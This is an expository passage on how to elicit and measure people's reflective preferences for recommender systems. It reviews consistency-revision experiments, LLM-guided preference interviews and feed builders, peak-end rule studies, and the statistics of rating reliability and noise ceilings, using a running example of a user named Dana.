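Leonard Savage noticed on his own that his two choices between gambles conflicted, and he changed one. Economists have since modeled experiments on his experience, in which they find out which principles a person accepts, show the person where their choices violate one, and let them revise.

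In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, would accept six standard rules of rational choice. The choices were between lotteries, drawn as coloured circles. Under one rule, someone who picks black from black, grey and white also picks black when the only options are black and grey. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, and either decision could affect their pay. The researchers mixed in six control rules that reversed the real ones, such as a rule that a person who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A. Participants accepted the real rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time.

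Participants then chose between actual lotteries, which the researchers had picked because people tend to break the rules on them. Accepting a rule made no detectable difference to how often people broke it. Finally, participants were shown each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices, with a neutral explanation. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or change neither.

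Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online version with 500 people, which tested one rule, independence, and its opposite. Under independence, if someone prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery shouldn't change the preference. Savage's first answers broke this kind of principle. The table gives the percentage of conflicts that ended each way.

| Response to a conflict | Lab, six real rules | Lab, upside-down rules | Online, independence | Online, upside-down independence |
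|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choices to fit the rule | 47 | 20 | 31 | 31 |
| Dropped the rule | 13 | 35 | 24 | 22 |
| Left the conflict alone | 37 | 33 | 40 | 41 |
| Other changes | 3 | 11 | 5 | 6 |

In the laboratory, people who resolved a conflict between their choices and a real rule usually changed their choices. With the upside-down rules, they more often dropped the rule. Results varied a lot between the real rules. People changed their choices to fit the black-grey-white rule in 78% of conflicts, but to fit independence in only 34%.

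Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, without first asking them to endorse rules. They presented the same investments in different ways, for instance as a two-stage gamble and as the equivalent single draw. If a student's answers differed, they showed the student both on screen and asked whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students who thought their answers should match then said which one better represented their preference, but could still change their mind and keep both.

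Of these students, 237 returned two to four weeks later and repeated the procedure. Across both sessions, students revised their inconsistent answers to make them consistent 46% of the time. Inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of the possible total at the start to 8.4% at the end. The share of riskier choices rose by about 0.4 percentage points with each stage of reconsideration, but a fuller statistical model showed no systematic change in the students' risk aversion.

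### Do people reconsider or just tidy up?

People may change their answers because the screen makes inconsistency look like a fault. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both Nielsen and Rehbeck's method and a rival method that confronts people directly as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching".

The online results make this worry hard to dismiss. People changed their lottery choices to fit a nonsensical rule exactly as often as they did to fit independence, the sensible rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that independence is complicated and that online answers are noisier. Far fewer people had also accepted the nonsensical rule in the first place. Still, for independence and these participants, the revisions are very weak evidence of what anyone thinks on reflection. Participants with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed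 their lottery choices about twice as often as they dropped independence, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. If careful thought led people to the rule, we would expect the high scorers to be the ones who more often changed their choices to fit it.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already matched, and the students changed these only 1.9% of the time. This shows that people don't switch merely because someone asks them to think again. But a student anxious to look consistent would also have left matching answers alone, so this result can't rule out pressure towards consistency.

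Better evidence comes from the principle that a choice shouldn't depend on whether the person reached it by turning down a safe option earlier. Students broke this principle about as often at the end (14.2% of possible cases) as at the start (13.9%). General pressure to be consistent should have reduced this rate along with the others.

Benjamin and colleagues also compared students' answers across the two sessions. Before any revision, the answers matched 68.1% of the time. After revision, they matched 72.2% of the time. This rise would be expected if reconsidering brings people closer to a stable preference. But it is small compared with the fall in inconsistencies, and much of the improvement in consistency seems to have lasted only for the session.

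When students explained why they had revised, they gave an initial mistake as the reason in 45.7% of answers and "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want" in 38.4%. Benjamin and colleagues interpret both reasons as endorsing the principle. The second is just as consistent with the procedure partly creating the preference it records.

Preferences about videos don't have exact consistency rules like those for lotteries. Dana's 6 for enjoying the quarrels and her 2 for whether they were worth her time don't conflict, so an app would have no reason to query them. It could reasonably query a circular ranking, in which she puts the sketch above the tap video, the tap video above her friend's clip, and the clip above the sketch. It could also query two answers that are hard to act on together. In either case, Dana needs to be free to keep her answers, and the app should store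 the originals.

A team can test whether the challenge is worth including by asking some people the same questions again a few weeks later. If the revised ratings match the new answers no better than the original ratings do, the challenge has made the data neater but has not improved it.

### A form for one video

The form below combines these methods for the quarrel compilation. Dana's answers are invented, and the times are rough guesses. The time for the challenge has some support, since online participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment took roughly half a minute before their first click on a conflict.

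| When | What Dana sees | Her answer | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | Which of these four kinds of video would you like tomorrow evening? | Comedy, practical | 20 |
| A week after | Title, still and a short silent clip | None needed | 15 |
| | Did you enjoy it? Was it worth your time? | 6 and 4 | 15 |
| | You watched for 14 minutes from 11.20 pm. What would you probably have done instead? | Gone to bed | 30 |
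| | Has anything come of it since, good or bad? | Tired at work | 20 |
| | Was it worth your time? How many like it would you ideally watch in a week? | 2 and five | 30 |
| | You gave it 2 for worth but would ideally watch five a week. Change either answer, or keep both? | Changes five to one | 40 |
| | Are you happy with these answers, or do you have no settled view? | Happy | 10 |

The total is three minutes. Dana answers the question about worth twice, so the team can see that her rating fell from 4 to 2 after she saw the record and thought about what followed. The final 2 is the reflective rating. The team records her choice from the day before in a separate column because she had different information when she made it. They don't show it to her again, in case shame makes her agree with it.

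The form doesn't include a question about why Dana liked or disliked the video. Her reasons would help to distinguish snobbery from a change of mind, but Morewedge and colleagues note that people often know which option they prefer without knowing how they came to prefer it. Dana can more reliably report that she was tired the next day.

If each reflective rating takes three minutes, a person can make twenty in an hour. Benjamin and colleagues paid $40.25 for a session scheduled to last two hours. At that rate, one rating costs about a dollar, while Milkman and colleagues paid strangers 25 cents per film, before bonuses, for a pair of quick ratings. Ten thousand reflective ratings would take 500 hours and cost about $10,000, which a large platform could easily afford.

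Users' patience is harder to get. Dana would need fifteen minutes to rate all five videos, or a little less if the app skipped the challenge whenever her answers were consistent. People also reconsider less as they tire. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment with more conflicts to resolve, participants left 33% of the first conflicts unresolved and 65% of the last. An app would probably do better to ask Dana about one or two videos at a time.

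## Does guided reflection bring out different preferences?

The form for Dana's video asks everyone roughly the same questions in the same order. Interactive methods adapt to what the person says or does. For example, a language model might ask Dana why she gave a rating, or an app might prompt her while she scrolls. These methods can bring up things a fixed form would miss, but they also suggest ideas she might never have thought of.

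Suppose a chatbot asks Dana why she gave the quarrels a 6, and she says they were funny. It then asks whether it matters to her that the people in the clips never agreed to appear on camera. She says it does, and lowers her rating to 3. The transcript would look the same whether she changed her mind after considering something she had overlooked, had felt uneasy all along and only now found the words, or went along with the chatbot because its suggestion sounded decent.

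### Turning a conversation into a model

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, describe a chat system that learns what one person means by a value such as respect. Their first test case is a simulated farm, a six-by-six grid divided into four orchards with one farmer each. A blue farmer earns rewards for picking apples and nothing for collecting rubbish. Participants watch short recordings of the farm and judge whether the blue farmer behaves respectfully. The dialogue has five steps:

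1. Software sorts more than 1,000 recordings into groups of similar ones and picks the most typical recording from each, so that a handful of examples covers very different behaviour.
2. The participant says whether the blue farmer is respectful in each example and explains why in one to three sentences.
3. A language model reads these critiques, guesses which features the participant is going by, and lists others to consider. It might say that staying in one's own orchard seems to matter, then bring up collecting rubbish and stealing apples.
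4. The participant says whether the guess is right and whether the other features matter. Anyone whose view has changed can go back and explain the first examples again.
5. The language model uses the transcript to judge new recordings and asks about the one it is least sure of. The participant's explanation then joins the transcript.

To find that recording, the system reads off the probability $p_1$ that the language model gives to "respectful" and the probability $p_0$ that it gives to "disrespectful". Its uncertainty is

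$$U = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|.$$

A recording with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, while one with 0.99 and 0.01 has an uncertainty of 0.02. The system would ask about the first because the answer is likely to be more informative.

The language model rereads the whole transcript each time it judges another recording, so no new model is trained. In Dana's case, it would use a conversation about five videos to estimate her reflective rating of a sixth. In the notation of the prediction task, the transcript becomes part of the context $c$.

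*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) calls the result a verbal reward model. It reports the same two studies as the 2024 paper, so they count as one piece of evidence. In one study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo judged respect on the farm. In the other, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when either choice would harm someone. After the dialogue, each participant labelled 50 scenes, and the researchers used 20 of these to test the models. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

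| Model | Farm | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript with reflection | 68 | 65 |
| Transcript without reflection | 59 | 53 |
| Small neural network for each person, 30 labels | 59 | 79 |
| One small neural network for everyone, 30 labels per person | 48 | 77 |

The farm figures average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful scenes, so guessing would score 50%. Reflection added 9 percentage points on the farm (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and 12 points for the car (4 to 27).

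The transcript models needed only four examples per person on the farm and six for the car, which Blair and colleagues count as an advantage over the neural networks. But the number of examples is a poor measure of a person's effort. In the car study, the dialogue took about 18 minutes and labelling 50 scenes took about 12. At that pace, 30 labels would take about seven minutes, and they produced a model that was 14 points more accurate. On the farm, where people disagreed more about what respect meant, the longer dialogue was worth the extra time. The language models named in the papers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, are old, so a current one might do better with the same transcripts.

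The comparison between the two transcript models is more informative about reflection, but it has a flaw. Blair and colleagues explain in the 2024 paper that the non-reflective version received only the critiques participants wrote before the language model offered its guess and alternatives. The reflective version also received a direct statement of which features mattered, so it would probably have predicted better even if nobody had reconsidered anything. In the car study, only one of the nine participants revised their first explanations, yet the gain still appeared. Blair and colleagues reasonably take this to suggest that the dialogue helps people communicate views they already hold.

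On the farm, the dialogue seems to have changed some views as well. Seven of the 21 participants went back to their first explanations. In interviews, some said the system's suggestions had helped them narrow what they meant by respect, and others said they had considered things they hadn't thought of before. At least one participant kept their original definition.

These changes make the accuracy figures harder to interpret, because participants labelled the 50 scenes after the dialogue. If the language model suggests that respectful farmers collect rubbish and a participant adopts the idea, it appears in both the transcript and the labels used to test predictions from that transcript. The prediction would then be correct whether the participant had discovered something about respect or had just picked up a convenient rule from the model. Labels collected before the dialogue would have shown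 how much the suggestions changed participants' judgements.

### Interviews that produce a feed

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an interview to write the instructions for a feed on Bluesky, a social network that lets users build their own feeds. They argue that people want custom feeds but can't foresee all the choices involved. For example, someone who asks for funny posts may not think to mention how much sarcasm they will tolerate.

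A language model interviews the user, asking first what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, and finally which qualities a post should have, such as tone. After each answer, the user rates how important that preference is. The model then writes a specification that describes posts from ideal to unacceptable. The system uses it to discard irrelevant posts and rank the rest.

Some answers just state more clearly what the person already wanted. One participant had asked for news about "my community", and when the interviewer asked where that was, the participant said northeast Ohio, presumably without needing to reflect. Another had asked for posts about the Buffalo Bills and the Seattle Mariners. The interviewer asked whether sports updates should be strictly factual or could include some fan excitement, and the participant chose factual and rated this as essential. The participant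 may have long preferred factual updates, or may have chosen them because they sounded more sensible.

All 400 participants began by describing a feed without help. Half then took the interview. The other half read instructions to consider the same things, such as the feed's purpose, its topics and how they wanted to feel while using it, and wrote a second description. Each participant then saw the top 20 posts from both of their feeds, chosen from a pool of 20,000.

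Of those who took the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred the feed from their first description and 23% had no preference. In the group with written instructions, 33% preferred the second feed, 28% preferred the first and 37% had no preference. Interviewed participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the first feed. They reported slightly less frustration than the other group and about the same mental effort.

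The written-instructions group makes this a stronger test than most, because it shows that a second attempt with a list of things to consider isn't enough to produce a feed people clearly prefer. But the groups also differed in who wrote the final text. In the written-instructions group, the system worked from participants' own words, while after the interview a language model wrote a detailed grading scheme. In one case, two sentences about unbiased, well-sourced news became a page that included penalties for capital letters and excessive emojis. A language model could have expanded the unaided descriptions in a similar way without asking any questions. Adding a third group with descriptions expanded this way would show how much the questions contributed.

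One result does suggest that the interview changed people's standards. Interviewed participants rated the posts from their first feed lower than the group with written instructions did, although everyone had written the first description before the researchers assigned them to a group. The odds of a higher rating were 1.36 times as great in the group with written instructions. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview led people to think harder about what they wanted. The first feed may also have suffered by comparison, since participants rated both feeds in the same sitting and mediocre posts look worse beside better ones. Asking people to rate the first feed before they saw the second would separate these explanations.

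The interview could also make a feed too narrow. Many who preferred their first feed complained that the interview feed was repetitive. One participant asked for Star Wars posts both times, but some posts in the interview feed seemed unrelated to Star Wars. Popowski and colleagues explain that extra preferences can dilute the main one when there are few suitable posts. The interviewer tried to prevent this by accepting "no preference" as an answer. Still, someone asked about tone will often name one, and the ranking then acts on a preference that may barely matter to them.

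The participants also judged their feeds within the same session of about 40 minutes. The specification came from a reflective procedure, but the ratings of individual posts were closer to momentary reactions. The experiment can't show whether people would still prefer the interview feed after using it for a month.

*BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes Bonsai, a system that shows users more directly how their words become a feed. A language model first turns a plain request into proposed sources and rules for what to include. The system then collects posts from those sources, and a language model scores them against the rules. The user decides how to balance relevance, recency and popularity in the final order, and can edit the result at any time.

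Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai over several weeks. They reported finding relevant posts, filtering out irrelevant or toxic ones and feeling more in control, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to. Some enjoyed the work, while others found it mentally tiring. Because the rules are visible, users can delete any that the language model invented, which gives them some protection against unwanted suggestions. But they still start from the model's draft, and leaving a rule in place takes less effort than questioning it. The study relies on interviews about people's experience with Bonsai, so it can't show whether their preferences changed or they only expressed them more clearly.

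### Prompts while scrolling

Both feed builders ask for most of the thinking up front. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, spread it over everyday use with a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. A user of their system, Compass, names something to see more of or avoid, such as scientific fun facts, and a language model turns it into a short list of matching content. As the user scrolls, Compass shows three main kinds of prompt:

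- When it is unsure whether a video fits a preference, it asks.
- When the user likes or dislikes a video, it suggests a new preference on that subject.
- Every so often, it summarises what the user has been watching and how each preference has affected the feed.

Compass also changes what the user sees. It removes videos that match an "avoid" preference. If fewer than 6% of the videos from the last 48 hours match a "see more" preference, it plays and likes suitable videos in a background tab so that YouTube will recommend others like them. If that works too slowly, it inserts videos into the feed. As a side effect, YouTube's logs will include likes that no person gave, which matters for anyone who trains on behavioural signals.

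Barua and colleagues recruited 15 people through personal contacts and word of mouth, and alternately assigned them to Compass (eight people) or a baseline version (seven). Baseline users had to open a separate page to manage their preferences. The baseline steered YouTube once when a user created a "see more" preference, then again only if the user pressed a button. Participants used their assigned version for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days, and agreed not to use YouTube on the same account between sessions.

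| Average per participant | Compass | Baseline | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinements to existing preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| Share of videos matching a "see more" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% | 0.009 |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% | 0.001 |
| Share of videos matching an "avoid" preference | 6.5% | 19.0% | 0.082 |
| Self-rated control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 | 0.032 |

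Most of the large gap in refinements comes from a single feature. Of the 92 refinements by Compass users, 76 were example labels, which marked a video as fitting or not fitting a preference. The baseline version apparently didn't offer these. Excluding these labels, Compass users made two refinements each, while the entire baseline group made only one in total. The two groups created almost the same number of preferences, about ten per person. The prompts therefore got people to spell out what their preferences covered, but not to state more of them.

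The preferences also don't look especially deep. People asked for *Malcolm in the Middle*, Beatles history and New York restaurants, and asked to avoid AI-generated videos. Barua and colleagues note that participants mostly named topics and seldom mentioned pacing, variety or compulsive use. They suspect that prompts inside a feed draw attention to whatever is on the screen. With Compass, Dana might well have asked for more plumbing videos, but she would have been less likely to ask for help getting to bed on time.

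Compass recorded how often people went along with its suggestions. It proposed a new preference 67 times, and participants accepted 18 of these proposals, closed 34 and scrolled past 15. They scrolled past 72% of all 506 prompts. These participants clearly didn't feel obliged to agree. But ignoring a notification is easier than contradicting a chatbot that is waiting for a reply, so people may agree with the dialogue systems more often.

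The difference in matching videos mainly shows that Compass delivers what people ask for. It ran its background steering 21.5 times per person, compared with 5.9 times in the baseline, and inserted 107 videos directly. Its share of matching videos started high and stayed level, while the baseline share rose by about six percentage points per session without catching up. The measure is also rough. A video can match a topic someone asked for, such as gaming, and still not be worth watching. A classifier decided which videos counted as matches, and when the researchers compared its method with participants' own labels, 79% of the matches it identified were correct, but it missed 41% of the relevant videos.

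The self-ratings come closer to measuring whether users found the viewing worthwhile. Compass users rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent than baseline users did, but neither difference was statistically significant. A study of 15 people can miss a moderate effect, so these results don't show that Compass failed. In interviews, Compass users said they were more mindful of what they watched. However, the groups differed before the trial. Five of the seven baseline users normally spent at least two hours a day on social media, and none of the eight Compass users did. Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive.

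### Correcting a machine's draft

A system can also describe the user and wait for corrections instead of asking questions. *Co-Authoring the Self* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added such a "self-portrait" to MovieLens, a film recommendation site. A language model used each user's past ratings to write short accounts of their recent interests, long-term likes and long-term dislikes. Users could edit all three, and the system considered their changes when it next updated the text. The edits did not affect recommendations.

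Over eight weeks, 216 of 1,775 active users edited their self-portrait. They kept nearly two-thirds of the sentences about long-term likes, but deleted or completely rewrote more than half of those about dislikes. One user changed a claim about disliking films with strong female characters to "Reality TV is garbage". The researchers had checked a sample of 100 sets of summaries and found 98% faithful to the topics that the software extracted from users' ratings. The summaries could therefore describe the data accurately but misrepresent the user. One user explained that they rated films they had watched with other people, so the ratings didn't reflect their own taste.

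These edits are good evidence that people don't simply accept a machine's account of them. Sun and colleagues propose summaries that are "productively wrong", plausible enough to engage with but inaccurate enough to provoke a correction. The risk is that users will leave some plausible errors uncorrected. A user who leaves a sentence alone may agree with it, or may not care enough to change it.

It is less clear whether editing led to further reflection. People who edited at least twice changed their old film ratings 149% more often than people who never edited, after the researchers adjusted for earlier activity. But users chose whether to edit, and there was no control group. Sun and colleagues describe the 1,559 people who didn't edit as having read and reflected on their summaries, but opening the page was voluntary, so some may never have seen them. Keen users who were already reconsidering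 their ratings may also have been more likely to edit. The effect was statistically small. Four people who described their taste before and after the trial mostly gave more specific descriptions the second time, which fits the idea that a draft helps people find words.

### Controls that would tell the explanations apart

None of these studies can fully distinguish whether people formed a new view, stated an existing one more clearly, or agreed with a suggestion. A better experiment would have everyone rate a set of videos before any conversation. Some people would then talk to the chatbot, while others would spend the same time writing about their preferences unaided. If the chatbot transcripts predict the earlier ratings better than the unaided writing does, the conversation has helped people state views they already held. The language model should condense both kinds of text into the same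 format, so that the chatbot group doesn't benefit just from having better-organised notes.

To test for agreement, the researchers could randomise what the chatbot suggests. One group hears that the quarrel videos may be unfair to people who never agreed to appear in them. Another hears that the videos may hold rude drivers to account. A third has a conversation of the same length that never mentions the people in the clips. Call the average ratings afterwards $r_-$, $r_+$ and $r_0$. Then

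$$\text{pull} = r_+ - r_-, \qquad \text{reminder} = \frac{r_+ + r_-}{2} - r_0.$$

The pull is large when people follow whichever suggestion they hear. The reminder effect is large when both suggestions move ratings in the same direction, as would happen if people had overlooked the drivers but cared about them once reminded. Suppose $r_0$ is 5. If $r_-$ is 3 and $r_+$ is 3.4, the pull is only 0.4 and the reminder effect is −1.8, which suggests that people had overlooked something they cared about. If $r_-$ is 3.5 and $r_+$ is 6.5, the pull is 3 and the reminder effect is zero, which suggests that the chatbot's suggestions largely determine the answer.

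A large pull could mean that people were being polite or that they found the argument they heard convincing. Asking them to rate the videos again a few weeks later, without the chatbot, would help distinguish the two, because polite agreement should fade faster than real persuasion. Some people may just remember and repeat their last answer, though. Averages can also hide opposite preferences about the same thing, so the researchers would need enough ratings from each person to check for them.

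A team building Dana's app could take some simple precautions without running the whole experiment. The chatbot could ask open questions first and save its suggestions for the end. The app could record whether Dana or the chatbot first raised each consideration. If she lowers the quarrels from 6 to 3 only after the chatbot mentions the people on camera, the team can check whether she chooses 3 again in a later conversation where the chatbot doesn't mention them.

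## How far can a reflective rating be trusted?

If Dana gives the quarrels a 3 again in a second conversation, the team learns that her rating is repeatable, though she could be repeating a mistake. A rating given a week later depends on what Dana remembers, how she feels that day and what she would like to be true of herself. Some of these influences push ratings in a consistent direction, while others vary at random. Averaging more ratings reduces the random error but not the consistent error.

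### Peaks, endings and missing minutes

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds, then continued for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree but remained unpleasant. When the students had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 picked the long one, although it contained all the pain of the short trial and more.

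According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge a past episode by roughly averaging its most intense moment and its last one, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people judged a stranger's whole episode from discomfort ratings given every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. They thought 2-5-8 was much worse than 2-5-8-4. The longer episode has more total discomfort (19 against 15), but its peak and end average 6 instead of 8.

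The cold-water results fit this rule. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 students felt little or no relief, and 6 of them chose the short trial. Kahneman and colleagues call the preference for the long trial a mistake, because they doubt that anyone offered a towel after 60 seconds would have kept a hand in the water. They also report that patients' memories of a colonoscopy depended on the worst and final moments. The procedure took from 4 to 69 minutes, but its length made no significant difference to how patients judged it, immediately or a month later.

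By the same rule, a compilation that ends with its best clip could earn a higher delayed rating than one with more good clips but a dull final minute. Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, found a similar pattern among 32 students who learned English words on a Chinese vocabulary app. The students' overall feeling about the task correlated at 0.76 with the average of its peak and end, but at only 0.31 with the average across all its pages. However, they rated the pages just after the session, while watching a recording of it, so their overall impression may have affected those ratings.

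In a follow-up with 56 students, Xie and Li added colour and cartoon figures to the task-completion page, the final check-in page, or both. Either change made students feel better about the whole task. A platform could presumably raise its delayed ratings by decorating the last screen without changing the videos.

The rule seems weaker for ordinary experiences. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in three national samples on how people rate a whole day. The best predictor of their ratings was the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, and people largely ignored how the day ended. *Mental effort and discomfort* studied a demanding mental task and found that the average, the peak and the end each helped predict what people remembered. Dana's evening on the sofa is more like an ordinary day than a colonoscopy,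 so a designer shouldn't assume that endings dominate her ratings.

A reminder of the duration may help. Most of the cold-water students could say which trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use this knowledge when they chose. Kahneman and colleagues therefore attribute the neglect of duration to inattention rather than forgetting. Telling Dana that she watched for fourteen minutes draws her attention to the duration.

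### Other errors in a later rating

Recommender researchers have found that people rate an item lower the longer ago they experienced it. In ordinary rating logs, part of this decline could arise because people rate the films they loved sooner than the others. Assigning the delay at random rules out that explanation.

The basis of the judgement may also change. The outpatient study cites evidence that peaks and endings predict judgements less well from some point between three and seven weeks after the event, when people rely more on general knowledge about it. After two months, Dana's rating of the sketch may mostly reflect her opinion of the comedian. The delay may matter less over shorter periods. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* describes an experiment with film clips in which the length of the delay did not affect the overall ratings.

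People also contradict themselves without any obvious cause. In *Assessment of Prediction Techniques* (2017), people rated the same film trailers several times, and only 27% were consistent throughout. Almost half gave three or more different answers. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017), which also used repeated ratings of trailers, found that 35% were consistent. When people rated whole films more than once on a five-star scale, the root-mean-square gap between two rounds, an average that gives large gaps more weight, ranged from about 0.56 to 0.82 stars.

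Socially desirable answers are harder to measure, because nobody has Dana's honest answer to compare with the one she gave. *Do I Follow My Friends or the Crowd?*, an analysis of online film ratings, found that users gave higher ratings when more of their friends could see them. This suggests that an audience matters, but it doesn't show that people overrate documentaries and underrate comedies, and Dana's reviews are private. She may still think of the company as an audience, or want to impress herself. A designer could tell a random half of users that nobody at the company will see their individual answers, provided this is true, and check whether they rate lectures lower relative to sketches than the other half does.

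How an episode ends can also affect how people remember feeling during it. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that when an episode ends in disappointment, people may leave out the pleasure they took in hoping for a better result. If Dana spends two hours absorbed in a football match and her team concedes in the last minute, she may later say that the evening was wasted, even though she enjoyed the match. The app could ask her to rate the match as if she had stopped watching five minutes before the end, though people may find it hard to ignore the result.

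### How the two ratings affect each other

Dana's mood can also affect her reflective rating. *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* notes that the emotions and memories present when someone is asked about their preferences can influence the answer. If Dana is miserable when she reviews her evening, she may rate everything lower. If she also tends to open the app when she is miserable, the same mood will have affected her quick ratings. Her quick and reflective ratings will then agree more closely than the preferences they are meant to measure.

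People may also infer what they wanted from what they did. Dana sees that she watched the quarrels for fourteen minutes and concludes she must have liked them. Something like this may have happened in the cold-water experiment. After choosing, students said on average that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall than the short one, which can't have been true for most of them. They may have been making sense of their choice. Or a more favorable memory of the long trial may have produced both the choice and the comparison, which is closer to Kahneman and colleagues' explanation.

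A quick rating could influence the later one more directly if Dana remembers giving the quarrels a 6 and doesn't want to contradict herself. The evidence on this is fairly reassuring. When Kahneman and colleagues repeated their experiment without asking students to report discomfort during the trials, 24 of 37 still chose the long trial, close to the original proportion. In the film-clip experiment, overall ratings were also similar whether or not people gave moment-to-moment ratings. But moving a dial while a hand aches leaves a person less to stay consistent with than giving a video a definite score. A team can check for this effect by collecting quick ratings for only a random half of the items and comparing the later ratings of the two halves.

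### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model can't predict random error, so the inconsistency in people's answers sets an upper limit on accuracy, called the *noise ceiling*. To derive it, split each rating into a stable part $T$ and an error $e$ that changes every time:

$$m = T_m + e_m, \qquad r = T_r + e_r.$$

$T_m$ is the average that Dana's momentary ratings of an item would settle on if she could rate it many times with no memory of her earlier answers, and $T_r$ is the same for her reflective ratings. The *reliability* of a rating is the share of its variation between items that comes from the stable part:

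$$\rho_m = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T_m)}{\mathrm{Var}(m)}, \qquad \rho_r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T_r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}.$$

If the errors are independent of each other and of the stable parts, they don't contribute to the covariance, so $\mathrm{Cov}(m,r) = \mathrm{Cov}(T_m,T_r)$. Dividing by the standard deviations of $m$ and $r$ gives

$$\mathrm{corr}(m,r) = \mathrm{corr}(T_m,T_r)\,\sqrt{\rho_m\,\rho_r} \;\le\; \sqrt{\rho_m\,\rho_r},$$

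because no correlation is greater than 1. With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.48}$, or about 0.69. A team that finds a correlation of 0.45 between quick and reflective ratings might conclude that they have little in common. Dividing by the ceiling gives an estimate of 0.65 for the stable parts, which is a good deal closer.

This limit applies when the momentary rating is the only predictor. A model that also uses the item, the context and the behaviour can make up for some of the noise in $m$, but not for the noise in $r$. Its correlation with the reflective ratings therefore can't exceed $\sqrt{\rho_r}$, which is 0.89 here, and its average squared error can't fall below $(1-\rho_r)\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$. If reflective ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, even the best model will typically miss by about 0.67 points.

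Recommender researchers call this smallest achievable error the *magic barrier*. The difference between a person's two ratings of a film contains two independent errors, so its variance is twice that of one error. Dividing the gaps of 0.56 to 0.82 stars between repeated ratings by $\sqrt{2}$ gives a barrier of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 stars, assuming tastes didn't change between rounds.

*The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) adds that the barrier is uncertain, since it depends on which answers people give on the day. It compares three recommenders over repeated rounds of ratings by the same users. One of them is the best possible predictor, but it can score worst in some rounds. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* also shows that repeating the measurement can reverse the ranking of two systems. So if two models are both close to the barrier, a small difference between their scores on a single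 round of ratings is weak evidence that one is better.

### Estimating reliability

Researchers usually estimate reliability by asking people the same question twice and correlating the two sets of answers, a measure called *test-retest reliability*. If the rounds are an hour apart, people may repeat answers they remember, which makes the ratings look more reliable than they are. After six months, real changes in taste make them look less reliable than they are. Letting people revise inconsistent answers can raise agreement within a session without making their answers more stable between sessions.

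A third round helps to separate noise from change. Write $c_{12}$ for the correlation between rounds one and two, and so on. Suppose the reliability $\rho$ is the same in every round and the stable part changes gradually. Each correlation is then $\rho$ multiplied by how well preferences persisted between those rounds. Since persistence from round one to round three is the product of the two shorter steps,

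$$\rho = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{23}}{c_{13}}.$$

If neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.64 and the first and last rounds at 0.512, the reliability is 0.8. Persistence from one round to the next is also 0.8, because $0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8$. Someone who saw only the 0.64 would attribute all the disagreement to noise, although about half of it came from people changing their minds.

Reliability also depends on which items people rate. Suppose the stable part of Dana's ratings has a variance of 3 across a random selection of videos, and the error has a variance of 1. Reliability is then 0.75. If a recommender has already removed everything she would hate, the stable variance might fall to 1, and reliability would drop to 0.5 even though she answers just as carefully. A team should measure reliability on the kind of videos it has to rank. It should also calculate reliability within each person, because differences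 between generous and harsh raters can make the pooled figure look high even when no individual ranks videos consistently.

### When errors agree

If the same mood or the same wording affects both ratings, the errors are no longer independent, and the correlation gains a second term:

$$\mathrm{corr}(m,r) = \mathrm{corr}(T_m,T_r)\sqrt{\rho_m\rho_r} + \mathrm{corr}(e_m,e_r)\sqrt{(1-\rho_m)(1-\rho_r)}.$$

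Take reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 again, and suppose the stable parts of the two ratings correlate at 0.5. If the errors are independent, the observed correlation is 0.35. If a shared mood makes the errors correlate at 0.5 as well, the observed correlation rises to 0.49. Dividing 0.49 by the usual ceiling of 0.69 gives 0.70 instead of the true 0.5, so the team would overestimate how closely quick ratings track considered ones. If the stable parts agreed perfectly, the same shared error would raise the observed correlation to 0.83, above the supposed ceiling. Collecting the two ratings on different days, with different wording, removes much of this shared error.

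### A design that separates the parts

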